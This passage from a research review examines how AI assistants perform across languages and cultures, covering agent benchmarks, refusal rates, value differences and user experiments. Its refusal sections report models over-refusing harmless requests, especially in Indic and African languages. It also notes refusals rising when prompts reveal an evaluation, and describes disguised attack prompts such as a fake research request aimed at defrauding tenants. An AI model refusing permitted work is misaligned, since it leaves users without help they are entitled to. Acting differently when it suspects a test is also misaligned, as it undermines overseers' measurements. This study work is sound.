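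The scoring was strict enough to fail a Chinese answer that kept the English words "Room 327". When Zhan and colleagues rescored 1,800 of the change-of-plan answers more leniently, success in Spanish rose from 55.0% to 63.7%, but success in Chinese barely changed from 52.5%, compared with 90.3% in English. They had prepared the Spanish versions with machine help and without a native speaker on the team, so the drop in Spanish is less certain than the drop in Chinese. All three languages have plenty of training text, so the study can't show how large the drop would be in a language with little, such as Hausa.

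An *agent*, a model that looks things up and takes actions over a long conversation, has more chances to go wrong. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) adapts a widely used English test of customer-service agents for Japan. One model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or fix a phone, and the agent has to solve the problem with software tools while following the company's rules. Yano and colleagues translated the test and replaced the names, addresses and airports with Japanese ones and the dollars with yen.

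Companies often define their software tools in English even when the customers speak Japanese, so the researchers also tried that arrangement on the phone-support tasks. The percentage of these tasks solved by some open-weight models was:

| Model | All in English | All in Japanese | Japanese conversation, English tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.5 | 96.2 | 98.5 |
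| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.4 | 89.8 | 85.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.7 | 64.6 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.1 | 50.0 | 31.0 |

The two best models in the table lost almost nothing in Japanese. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not tested with English tools, did better in Japanese (90.9%) than in English (85.1%). But gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-9B lost around 30 points. With English tools, Qwen3.5-9B lost another 19 points, although its score varied so much between runs that this figure is rough. A clash of values can't explain any of these losses, because a customer whose mobile data has stopped working doesn't disagree with the agent's priorities.

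Some failures came from a lack of local knowledge. Japanese speakers give the family name first, but when a customer introduced herself as Sasaki Haruka, the small Qwen3.5-4B searched the records for someone whose first name was Sasaki and found nobody.

Other failures came from the tests themselves. Yano and colleagues also made a version using only machine translation, in which a customer might give his name in Japanese script while the company's database held "Daiki Johnson" in Latin letters. On the retail tasks, faults in the test caused 54 of GLM-5.2's 342 attempts to fail in the machine-translated version and 4 in the careful version. Even in the careful version, the simulated Japanese customers sometimes ended the conversation before the agent had finished. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 279 of the 342 attempts in that version, and in 305 when the model playing the customer got its general guidelines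 in English.

Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 88.9% on phone support in English and 67.0% in Japanese. One line in the instructions, carried over from the English test, asked for output in a computer data format. Kimi-K3 followed it more literally in Japanese and sent customers data instead of sentences. Removing the line raised the Japanese score to 84.8%, so most of the apparent 22-point language gap came from that instruction.

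For a wider range of languages, the most current numbers are the developers' own. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for programmers, gives each Claude model's score on a translated exam of general knowledge as a percentage of the same model's English score:

| Language | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8 | 98.1 |
| Hindi | 99.4 | 96.6 |
| Swahili | 99.2 | 94.0 |
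| Yoruba | 98.5 | 87.0 |

In October 2025, the highest Yoruba score Anthropic listed was 78.9%. That score came from a different translation of the exam, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement in a year is clearly large. A Yoruba speaker's disadvantage on such questions now depends heavily on whether they use the strongest model or the small, cheap one.

Scores relative to English can make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose Haiku gets 90% of the English questions right. At 87.0% of that, it would get 78.3% right in Yoruba, and its errors would more than double, from 10% to almost 22%. The exam is also multiple choice, so the model never has to write good Yoruba, and Zhan and colleagues found most of the loss in writing. The scores leave out questions that went unanswered or that safety filters blocked, up to 1.7% of the total, so they would not include any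 loss from refusals.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Models refuse more harmless requests in some languages than in others, and a refusal is more likely than a misplaced surname to come from developer norms. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compares English with Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and other Indic languages. In all 20 comparisons, models refused harmless requests more often in the Indic language. They refused only 1.5% to 2.8% of these requests in English, depending on the model, so the direction of the gap is clear but its size is imprecise.

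The refusals seem better explained by a weakness in language or safety training than by a difference in values. The models may be worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones in these languages. If they instead applied a stricter norm in Hindi than in English, they should also refuse more of the harmful requests in Hindi, but the significant differences for those requests went in both directions.

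The odds of refusing a harmless Hindi request were about twice as high when the prompt explicitly stated that it was part of an evaluation as when it suggested real use. The increase was about the same in Bengali and nearly as large in Tamil. In English it was somewhat smaller and could have been due to chance. Over-refusal tests that are recognizable as tests may therefore exaggerate how often Hindi speakers meet refusals in daily life.

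Refusal rates for harmless prompts vary widely between models. In *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, the small Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, while Qwen and Llama models refused roughly 22–33% in most languages. GPT-4o and Grok 3 had the lowest rates. In *TukaBench* (2026), which covers English and six African languages, models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts. *TukaBench* attributes this to models reacting to alarming words instead of the meaning of the whole sentence. Refusals were also a problem in English, and the African languages differed more clearly in having more answers that were off-topic or incoherent.

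Most people's requests don't contain alarming words. *HealMed* (2026) counts refusals of medical questions in nine languages, with 400 answers per language from each model. GPT-4o refused none of the questions in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% (eight questions) in Zulu. Across all nine languages, it refused 0.44%, the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. An answer counted as a refusal only if it contained no useful information, so a vague reply telling a Zulu speaker to see a doctor might not have been counted. Still, outright refusal is now a very small part of what could go wrong when someone asks a leading model about their health in Zulu, and inaccurate answers are a bigger worry.

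Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics in the company's own tests. Claude Fable 5.1, the version for the general public, adds separate filters for fields such as cybersecurity, and the company expects these to keep blocking some harmless requests.

### Refusals and misunderstandings

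A model that doesn't understand a request will usually fail to carry it out, and researchers who count carelessly will record that failure as a refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes an audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that four small models gave to harmful requests and that an automatic judge had labeled not harmful. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% were either evasions about language or unusable text. Among larger models, genuine refusal was the most common outcome in every language.

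The same confusion affects claims that locally built models are safer. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 global models and 27 local ones on requests in the languages of ten countries, including the United States, Germany, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. It includes 450 attack prompts for each country, which are harmful requests in disguise. One South Korean prompt, written as a professor's research request, was meant to get help cheating tenants out of *jeonse*, the large lump-sum deposit that many Korean renters pay. Native speakers helped choose the material.

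Every answer to an attack falls into one of three groups. The model may give some help, refuse because it recognises the intent, or reply with something irrelevant or incoherent. The shares add up to the whole:

% helped + % refused + % irrelevant = 100

Among the local models, those that resisted attacks best tended to be the ones that replied with nonsense (the correlation between the first share and the last was −0.81). The global models almost never replied with nonsense.

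All of the prompts behind this number were attacks, so it does not show that the more resistant models fail on neutral requests. It is also partly due to arithmetic, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that helps with 90% of attacks can't give irrelevant replies to more than 10%. Better evidence comes from the seven local models that helped with fewer than 35% of attacks, four of which gave more irrelevant replies than refusals. CroissantLLM, a French–English model, helped with only 8.0% of attacks, but it also scored close to random guessing on a general knowledge exam.

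The benchmark also contains harmless requests, in a separate part on everyday cultural situations. There, the local models that had replied to attacks with nonsense were also less likely to give a relevant answer, with a rank correlation of −0.71. Using a small model trained at home on local text to remedy a value mismatch can therefore leave users worse off, because the model doesn't understand what they are asking.

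Weak language ability does not account for every refusal. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examines requests to remove the hate from hateful text, a task useful to moderators. Models wrongly refused far more of these requests in Spanish than in Chinese. Poor comprehension is an unlikely cause because Spanish is one of the best-supported languages, and text length made no difference. The proposed explanation is that the Spanish was informal or idiomatic. The models may also have refused less in Chinese because they failed to notice the insults, which would itself be a weakness.

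Refusals by Chinese-made models are the clearest case of developer norms limiting what a model will discuss. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in early 2025, it declined to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, though it wrote fluently about other history in both Chinese and English. Better language training would not have changed that, because the refusal was intended. The refusal hardly affects most users, but it could make the chatbot unusable for much of the work of a history teacher in Taipei or a journalist in Hong Kong.

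### When different advice is worse advice

Advice rarely has a correct answer to check against, so studies of advice across languages mostly measure whether the answers differ. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) found that GPT's answers were more interdependent and more holistic in Chinese than in English. Interdependent answers treat people more as members of families and groups than as separate individuals, and holistic answers explain events more by their context than by the character of the people involved. In Chinese, GPT was also more likely to recommend advertisements with an interdependent appeal.

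These tests measure how much a model's answers differ from its own English answers, not how good they are. If Chinese customers respond better to an advertisement about protecting the family, the Chinese answer is better for a firm selling insurance in Chengdu, and the shift has reduced a mismatch. The same shift could hurt a user who isn't typical of the language's speakers. A woman in Chengdu who wants to leave her parents' business may get more advice about family harmony than she would in English, even though she may want less of it.

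Newer models still state different values in different languages. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values*, a test from March 2026, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two smaller models to rate from 0 to 100 how important and positive sensitive topics are for society. The scores varied with the language of the prompt, and Arabic prompts moved them in broadly similar directions across the models. Because the test collected ratings rather than advice, it has the same limitation as the opinion questions from invented users.

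Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, comes closer to studying actual advice. It covers 309,815 real conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, drawn equally from 20 languages and three Claude models. Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in each conversation. The researchers then looked for values that tend to appear together and placed each conversation on four scales, one of which runs from warmth to rigour. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so that differences between languages would not merely reflect what people asked about.

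Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it used more polite language and humour and more often affirmed the user's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was also most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. The company gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

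Anthropic has not measured the effect on users and doesn't yet know how much of this variation is desirable. The four scales together capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's expressed values. Claude also did the labelling, so some of the difference could come from how it reads politeness in each language. The controls depend on the same labels.

Whether the Hindi speaker is worse off depends on what the answer contains. Suppose that under the business plan, the company would run out of cash in its eighth month. If both answers point this out and the Hindi one opens with praise, they differ only in manners, and each may suit its reader. If the Hindi answer leaves the problem out, it is worse advice, even if the user enjoys it. Researchers could test this by planting a known flaw in each plan and counting how often a model reports it in each language.

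The cultural part of XL-SafetyBench works rather like that. Each request describes an ordinary task that includes a local taboo or legal risk as a minor detail, and the model has to notice it without being asked. A Turkish user might plan to throw away leftover bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful. A Korean one might plan to write name tags in red ink. The score is the percentage of relevant answers that mention the problem:

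| Country | Average of 10 global models |
|---|---|
| United States | 69.5 |
| South Korea | 59.8 |
| Türkiye | 38.5 |
| India | 37.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 76.1% across all ten countries, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged only 11.5%. Most of the local models scored below 15%, so training on local text did not make them account for local customs.

Ignorance of the customs explains only part of this. When Choi and colleagues asked about the same customs in short, direct questions, the global models recognised the problem 83.2% of the time, compared with 49.9% when it was a detail in a larger task. When a model knows a rule but doesn't apply it, as with the wine for a Muslim family, the cause could be a value mismatch, or the model could have overlooked the detail. Even on American requests, where its norms should fit best, the average model missed about 30% of the problems, which suggests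 that inattention is common.

The models' language ability explains some of the gap between countries. For non-European languages, the models identified more of the problems when the request was in English, while for European languages they identified more when it was in the local language. A Hindi speaker might therefore get more culturally aware advice about India by asking in English, which is evidence against the idea that the models simply give less weight to Indian customs. However, general knowledge scores in each language did not fully explain the differences. The benchmark also has only one language per country, so it can't completely separate the effects of language and country.

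In this test, a good response mentions the customs that two educated native speakers per country considered worth mentioning. Their choices won't suit every user. A Turk who sees nothing wrong with throwing bread away may find a reminder not to do it preachy, and would then be better served by a model that leaves it out. The test also covers legal risks, such as blasphemy laws and bans on photography. Warnings about these are useful whatever the user believes, because the police will enforce the law anyway.

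## Experiments that measure work done with matched and mismatched assistants

Users correct a model's mistakes and ignore its bad ideas, which nobody does when the model answers test questions alone. A mismatch that looks serious in a survey might barely affect their work, or it might create extra effort that wouldn't show up in tests of the model alone. Experiments with people at work can measure this by comparing what people produce, and how fast, with assistants that fit them better or worse.

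### The same suggestions for Indians and Americans

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, directly measured the difference in how much people from two cultures gained from AI writing suggestions. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept only people who had lived in the same country all their lives. On a short values questionnaire, the two groups differed significantly on eight of ten values, including tradition, conformity and power.

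The Indian and American participants each wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the last was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A random 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans got suggestions from GPT-4o. Whenever these participants paused, up to ten words appeared in grey after the cursor, and they could press Tab to accept them or keep typing.

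GPT-4o's suggestions had an obvious Western slant. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. When Indians wrote about a public figure, its first suggestion never matched the person they ended up choosing, and was a Westerner in all but one case. The model adapted once the text included some Indian context, so part of the mismatch lasted only a few words.

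The average time per text was:

| | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions | 278.4 seconds | 232.0 seconds |
| With suggestions | 179.6 seconds | 161.1 seconds |
| Time saved | 98.8 seconds | 70.9 seconds |
| Share of time saved | 35.5% | 30.6% |

The Indians saved 28 seconds more than the Americans, and they also saved more as a share of the time the task took without AI. But the 28-second difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). The 95% confidence interval runs from the Indians saving 85.25 seconds more than the Americans to saving 29.58 seconds less, so the experiment was too small to rule out that Americans save more time.

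The true uncertainty is even greater, because the calculation treats all 472 texts as independent, although each person wrote four of them and slow typists are slow on all four. The times of Americans without suggestions also had a standard deviation of 240 seconds, more than their average, so a few people who took breaks while writing could have changed the result.

### Productivity per accepted suggestion

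The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that AI gave Americans greater efficiency gains. That claim rests on a different measure:

productivity per suggestion = (words written ÷ seconds taken) ÷ suggestions accepted

The Indian participants did significantly worse by this measure. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Indians had to rely more heavily on AI to reach similar productivity.

The trouble is that the first bracket contains a person's whole writing speed, including the speed they would have had with no AI at all. Suppose an Indian and an American each write 60 words, take the average time for their group and accept five suggestions:

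| | Indian | American |
|---|---|---|
| Words per minute without AI | 12.9 | 15.5 |
| Words per minute with AI | 20.0 | 22.3 |
| Words per minute added by AI | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Total speed per accepted suggestion | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Added speed per accepted suggestion | 1.42 | 1.37 |

The American scores 11% higher on total speed per suggestion, even though AI added slightly more speed for the Indian. The American's lead comes entirely from typing faster without AI. A fast typist who accepted one suggestion and gained no speed from it would get an excellent score on this measure.

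Dividing by accepted suggestions lowers the Indian participants' score further, because they accepted more of the suggestions they saw (25% in an average task, compared with 19%). Their *AI reliance*, the share of the final text that came from AI suggestions, was also higher, at 53% compared with 42%. Their greater use of suggestions may have more to do with language than values. Agarwal and colleagues cite a finding by Buschek and colleagues that non-native English speakers use such suggestions more than native speakers do.

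The claim may still reflect a real effect, with each suggestion helping Indians less. If the Indian in the example accepts six suggestions instead of five, the added speed per suggestion falls to about 1.2, below the American's 1.4. But accepting a suggestion takes one keypress, and people care about how soon they finish rather than how many suggestions they accept.

Agarwal and colleagues also limited this comparison to texts with at most seven accepted suggestions, because very few Americans accepted more than that. The limit makes the two groups more alike, but most of the texts it removes are Indian, and AI may have saved the most typing in the removed texts.

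### Suggestions that people changed

The paper reports further evidence of a poor fit: Indians modified at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their texts, compared with 59.4% for Americans (p < 0.001). The p-value is wrong, though the percentages are fine.

Agarwal and colleagues drew a random sample of the texts from each country, calculated the percentage with a modified suggestion, and repeated this 100 times. This method, called *bootstrapping*, is a good way to see how much a percentage might vary by chance. But they then ran a t-test that treated the 100 percentages from each country as independent observations, even though they all came from the same 65 people. Using 10,000 draws would have made the p-value far smaller without adding any participants.

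An ordinary comparison uses the number of texts, which was 144 for the Indians and 116 for the Americans:

standard error = √(0.635 × 0.365 / 144 + 0.594 × 0.406 / 116) ≈ 0.061

The difference between the groups is 0.041 (about 4 points), which is smaller than its standard error, so p is about 0.5. The Indian figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points lower than the American one to 16 points higher.

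Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret. The measure is whether a person changed at least one accepted suggestion in a text, and Indians accepted more suggestions, so they had more chances to change one.

### What the suggestions did to the writing

The strongest evidence of a drawback in this experiment is that Indian and American texts were more alike when people wrote with suggestions. Agarwal and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 means the same. The average similarity between an Indian text and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.

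Some convergence is likely when everyone borrows phrases from the same model, and the Americans' texts also became more like one another. But the Indians moved further toward the Americans than the Americans did toward them. With suggestions, Indians wrote more like unassisted Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, while Americans wrote more like unassisted Indians by only 0.12.

The researchers then trained a simple program to guess which country a writer came from. It was right 90.6% of the time for texts written without AI and 83.5% for texts written with it. On the leave emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60.0%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. This result comes from only 118 emails. The emails didn't mention food or festivals, and GPT-4o's suggestions for them were bland office phrases with no obvious national slant, yet the suggestions still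 removed most of what had made the Indian emails recognisable.

The change is easier to see in the other texts. An Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and honouring cows. Another who had AI suggestions wrote mostly about lights, sweets, new clothes and family gatherings. Someone writing about biryani without AI mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg and a date chutney, while someone with suggestions praised the dish's rich flavours and aromatic rice. These pairs were hand-picked, and different people wrote the two texts in each, so they illustrate the change but can't show how common it was.

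There is less evidence that the suggestions changed people's choice of subject. Of the Indians who wrote without suggestions, 13 out of 24 chose an Indian public figure, compared with 16 out of 36 of those who had them. Nobody in the unassisted group chose sushi as their favourite food, while it appeared in three of the assisted texts. With numbers this small, these differences could be due to chance.

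Indians used a more varied vocabulary with suggestions, about as varied as the Americans', which many writing teachers would call an improvement. Nobody rated the texts or asked the writers whether they were happy with them. A standard American phrasing might work perfectly well for the leave email, but the details matter much more in a text about the writer's favourite festival.

Part of the time Indian participants saved may have come from leaving out details they would otherwise have included. Someone who wants to mention Laxmi has to type it out, but can accept a suggestion about lights and sweets by pressing Tab. If everyone had to keep writing until they had said everything they wanted to, the Indian participants might have saved less time.

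The participants could learn about GPT-4o's values only from its suggestions. This matters because *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people rely on an AI less when researchers display its values.

### An Indian assistant for Indian writers

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an Indian model would do better, with 115 Indian participants and the same kinds of writing task. It compared suggestions from GPT-4o with those from Sarvam-M, a model built in India for Indian users. Sarvam-M preserved Indian writing style no better than GPT-4o, and both models' suggestions led to Westernised or exoticised descriptions.

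The likely reason is that Sarvam-M wasn't really a matched assistant. The researchers gave values surveys and questions about customs to six Indian models and six global ones. The Indian models were no closer to Indian norms than the global ones, and the average American respondent was a better guide to Indian values than any of the Indian models. Telling the models in various ways to answer as Indians made almost no difference. In some cases, extra training on Indian text left a model further from Indian culture than the global model it was built on.

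So the experiment can't show how a well-matched assistant would affect Indian writers, because neither group had one. It does show that the country where a company trains a model is a poor indicator of whose values the model has. Researchers who use a model's country of origin to define a match should first check that the model's values match the users'.

### Emails in two styles

A more reliable way to create a match is to write the same message in two styles. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) did this with 86 Japanese and 89 American employees in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*. They used the common distinction between *high-context* communication, which is indirect, softens requests with apologies and is more typical of Japan, and *low-context* communication, which is direct and more typical of the United States. The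 difference is partly one of values because it reflects how much weight people give to hierarchy and to sparing others embarrassment.

Each person wrote three emails to an imagined supervisor in their own language: one asking for a favour, one disagreeing with a decision and one refusing a task. They wrote the first email without AI. For the other two, they could click a button to get a draft, one high-context and one low-context. In the high-context draft asking for leave to attend a wedding, the writer apologises several times and calls the request selfish. In the low-context draft, the writer says that missing the wedding is not an option.

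GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the drafts in advance, and bilingual speakers translated them so that participants in both countries saw equivalent versions. This design is close to ideal for isolating the effect of values, because it pairs each of two groups with each of two assistants while keeping language ability and facts nearly constant.

To measure style, Sakai and colleagues counted features such as apologies and polite request forms per 100 words, and compared the count with each person's unassisted email:

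| | Japanese | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Change in style with the matching draft | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Change in style with the mismatched draft | 3.70 | 4.90 |
| AI reliance with the matching draft | 90.4% | 94.5% |
| AI reliance with the mismatched draft | 86.9% | 93.7% |

The paper emphasises that mismatched drafts changed people's style 10 to 16 times as much as matching ones, but this follows almost automatically from how heavily people relied on the AI. If about 90% of the final email comes from the draft, the email will have roughly the draft's style. The change will then be roughly the difference between the draft's style and the person's own, which is small when the draft already resembles their writing.

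What the experiment really shows is how little people edited. The effect of a match on AI reliance, averaged over both groups, is

½ × [(90.4 − 86.9) + (94.5 − 93.7)] ≈ 2.2 percentage points

The Japanese participants replaced three or four more words in every hundred when the draft was too direct for their culture. For the Americans, the difference was small enough to be chance. Sakai and colleagues suggest this is because a blunt email to a Japanese boss is risky, while an American who apologises too much risks very little. That sounds plausible, but they didn't test it.

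If the main harm of a mismatch were extra rewriting, the harm here would be small. The greater harm could come after people send the emails. Nobody timed the writers or showed the emails to real managers, so it is unknown whether the Japanese emails written from blunt drafts would have annoyed anyone. Asking Japanese and American managers whether they would approve the leave would make this a test of usefulness.

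Ordinary users may also face a weaker mismatch than these participants did, because the researchers picked the pairs of drafts that differed most. All three models wrote in a much more high-context style when prompted in Japanese than in English, so a Japanese employee who asks for a draft in Japanese will usually get one closer to their own style.

The analysis also leaves out anyone who didn't generate a draft both times. Among the Japanese, 96.6% generated both drafts, but only 64.0% of the Americans did. Some of the Americans who declined said that writing the email themselves felt more genuine. They would probably have edited a draft more than the Americans who stayed in the analysis.

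### Useful ideas for local audiences

*AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) comes closest to showing that a cultural match improves the work itself. The researchers compared the American ChatGPT with ErnieBot, from the Chinese company Baidu. They first gave versions 3.5 and 4 of both assistants multiple-choice questions from standard psychological scales. Unlike the Indian models, these assistants differed in the expected direction, and their answers largely reflected the norms, values and habits of thought of their home countries.

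In the next experiment, people from two cultures worked on creative problems with an assistant from their own culture or the other one. With a matching assistant, their solutions were more useful but not more novel. This benefit appeared only on local tasks, not on global ones. Tan and colleagues attribute it to *flow*, a state of being fully absorbed in a task, which was stronger with a matching assistant.

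They found the same pattern in a field study based on paired reports from supervisors and their subordinates. This study is valuable because it involves real jobs and doesn't rely only on people's opinions of their own work. But it is weaker evidence about causes than the experiment, because workers who use a domestic assistant may differ from those who use a foreign one in their English, their duties and their employers' rules. Tan's doctoral dissertation, *AI and creativity* (2024), is an earlier version of this research and reports much the same results, so it shouldn't count as a separate replication.

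The contrast between local and global tasks is the best clue to what caused the benefit. Different explanations predict different patterns:

| Why a matching assistant might help | Local task | Global task |
|---|---|---|
| The user and the assistant share values, so they work together better | Helps | Helps |
| The assistant is better in the user's language | Helps | Helps |
| The assistant knows more facts about the local audience | Helps | No effect |
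| The assistant shares the local audience's values | Helps | No effect |

The results fit the last two rows. If someone in Chengdu is planning a New Year promotion for a neighbourhood shop, ErnieBot may suggest something more useful because it can draw on knowledge of the foods, apps and customs people there use for the holiday. Local knowledge would be expected to make ideas more useful but not more novel, which matches the results. It could also explain the flow result, since users can stay absorbed more easily when they don't have to keep correcting their assistant.

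Someone who favours the shared-values explanation could reply that global tasks rarely involve values, so users and assistants have nothing to disagree about. Researchers could test this by asking Americans to solve Chinese problems with both assistants. If ErnieBot helps them as much as it helps Chinese users, the benefit comes from the match between the assistant and the audience, and depends little on the user's own values. Researchers could then give both assistants the relevant local facts to separate the effect of knowledge from that of values.

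Differences in overall quality between the assistants matter less because they cancel out when both groups use both assistants. An advantage in only one language would not cancel out, and there is some evidence that these models have such advantages. *Writing creativity, cohesion, and formal linguistic competence in LLMs* found GPT models more creative than Chinese ones at continuing stories in English, while in Chinese ERNIE was better at vivid imagery and GPT-4 was narrowly better at voice. In *Evaluating COPD care assistance*, three specialists rated answers in Chinese to questions about a lung disease, giving ErnieBot a median accuracy score of 9 and both versions of ChatGPT 8. But better Chinese should also help with global tasks, at least when people do them in Chinese, so the lack of a benefit there is evidence against language ability as the explanation.

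The language of the conversation can also make it less clear whether an assistant is matched to its user. Lu, Song and Zhang found that GPT's answers become more interdependent and holistic in Chinese, and MIT Sloan reports that the same is true of ERNIE. ChatGPT may therefore already be partly matched to a Chinese user who writes to it in Chinese.

Ratings of usefulness also depend on who gives them. *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor* found that Chinese and Western judges each rated stories by writers from their own culture as more appropriate. If judges of creative solutions do the same, a matched pair's idea may score higher partly because it sounds familiar. This isn't necessarily a bias for local tasks, because customers of a shop in Chengdu will also prefer what sounds familiar.

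So culture does seem to matter for some real work, but this is better evidence that local knowledge matters than that clashing values make assistants less useful. ChatGPT and ErnieBot have also changed a lot since version 4, and newer models probably know more about both countries.

### Matching personalities instead of values

*Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, but one that matched people with assistants on personality rather than values. A conscientious socialist and a conscientious libertarian share a personality trait but would want a think tank's advertisement to say very different things. The experiment is still useful for testing whether the fit between a person and an assistant can affect finished work.

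The 1,258 participants, all in the United States, answered ten questions that measured the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, a tendency to worry). Each then spent 40 minutes working with an assistant based on GPT-4o to make display advertisements for a real think tank's annual report. The assistant could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images. Its instructions gave it a high or low level of each trait, chosen at random, so it could have any of 32 personalities.

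The pairs made 7,266 advertisements. About 1,200 other people rated samples of them from 1 to 7 on the text, the image and how likely they themselves were to click. Ju and Aral also ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where the ads got nearly 5 million impressions.

The effect of a pairing is the number γ in

quality = effect of the person's traits + effect of the assistant's traits + γ × (person's trait × assistant's trait)

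If γ is negative, raising that trait in the assistant is worse for people who have more of the other trait. There are 25 pairings of a human trait with an assistant trait, and Ju and Aral corrected for testing so many. For overall quality, the clearest effects were all negative:

- Extraverted people with a conscientious assistant (p < 0.001).
- Conscientious people with an agreeable assistant (p = 0.01).
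- Neurotic people with a conscientious assistant (p = 0.049).

On X, advertisements that neurotic people made with a neurotic assistant got more clicks than their quality would predict (p = 0.036). No other pairing had an effect on clicks that remained statistically significant after the correction.

Ju and Aral's results look more like separate effects than a general rule for or against similarity between people and their assistants. All three harmful pairings combined different traits, and the one that clearly raised clicks combined the same trait. Extraverted people also wrote better text with an extraverted assistant. It is therefore strange that Ju and Aral interpret the results as showing that people work better with assistants whose traits complement their own than with similar ones.

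Ju and Aral checked whether the personality instructions had changed how the assistants wrote, and found that high and low versions of a trait differed by only 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations. If you picked a highly agreeable assistant and a highly disagreeable one at random, the agreeable one would sound more agreeable only about 55% of the time. It is surprising that such a weak treatment affected the advertisements at all. It might mean that stronger personalities would have much larger effects, or that some of these results would disappear if the experiment were repeated.

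The human traits were also not randomly assigned. Extraverts may differ from introverts in age, job or experience with AI, and one of those differences might explain why they did worse with a conscientious assistant.

Varying assistants' personalities could also keep people's work from becoming alike, which tends to happen when everyone uses the same assistant, as it did for the Indian and American writers. Ju and Aral cite an experiment by Wan and Kalman (2026) in which giving assistants different personalities eliminated this effect in creative work. Varying personalities wouldn't require anyone to work out each user's values first.

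Ju and Aral attribute the harm in these pairings to the assistant carrying out people's plans without questioning them. If they are right, matching values could also do harm, since an assistant that shares your priorities may be slower to notice when your plan is bad. But their evidence is thin. An automated analysis of the chats found that conscientious assistants asked extraverted people questions in 33.1% of messages, compared with 33.5% for less conscientious ones. Fewer than 1% of the assistants' messages contained open disagreement, so hardly anyone in the experiment worked with an assistant that argued back.

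## Experiments on trust, reliance and willingness to delegate

People don't use a tool they distrust, however good it is. Several experiments therefore measure what people think of an assistant and what they would let it do, rather than the work they finish with it.

*Trust* is a willingness to be vulnerable to the assistant's mistakes, and *reliance* means acting on its suggestions. *Delegation* goes further by letting the assistant act on the person's behalf. None of these measures performance, since people can trust a bad adviser or ignore a good one. A drop in trust may mean that someone has given up a useful tool or has correctly noticed its limits.

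### Opinions and ratings of competence

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had a representative sample of 1,000 people in the United Kingdom talk to GPT-5 for three to five minutes. Each conversation was about one of five topics, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich or whether space exploration is worth the money. Hidden instructions, chosen at random, made the assistant argue for one side or the other and behave like an extrovert or an introvert. Participants gave their own opinion and took a personality test before the conversation, and rated the assistant on five-point scales afterwards.

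They gave higher ratings when it argued for their side, while a matching personality made almost no difference:

| Rating of the assistant | Effect of matching opinion | Effect of matching personality |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Trust | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Satisfaction | 0.16 | −0.05 |

These coefficients are standardised, so a match one standard deviation closer was associated with trust 0.22 standard deviations higher. The effect is small and accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. The personality figures are slightly negative because introverts rated the introverted assistant lower than extroverts did, while both groups liked the extroverted one about equally.

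The competence ratings are the most revealing, because the same model argued both sides and people still rated it less competent when they disagreed with it. A mismatch can therefore lower people's opinion of an assistant's ability without changing the ability itself. This is a reason for caution with any measure based on users' impressions, including Hegemann and colleagues' scale of perceived value alignment.

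Participants also found the assistant more persuasive when it agreed with them, but their opinions moved further toward its position when it disagreed. Eder and colleagues suggest that models may be unusually good at persuading people who disagree with them. But some of this movement may have happened without any persuasion, because people who give a strong answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time. This drift would move them toward the position of an assistant that disagreed with them and away from that of one that agreed, so it could be mistaken for the assistant's influence. The experiment can't separate the two because it had no group that answered twice without discussing the topic.

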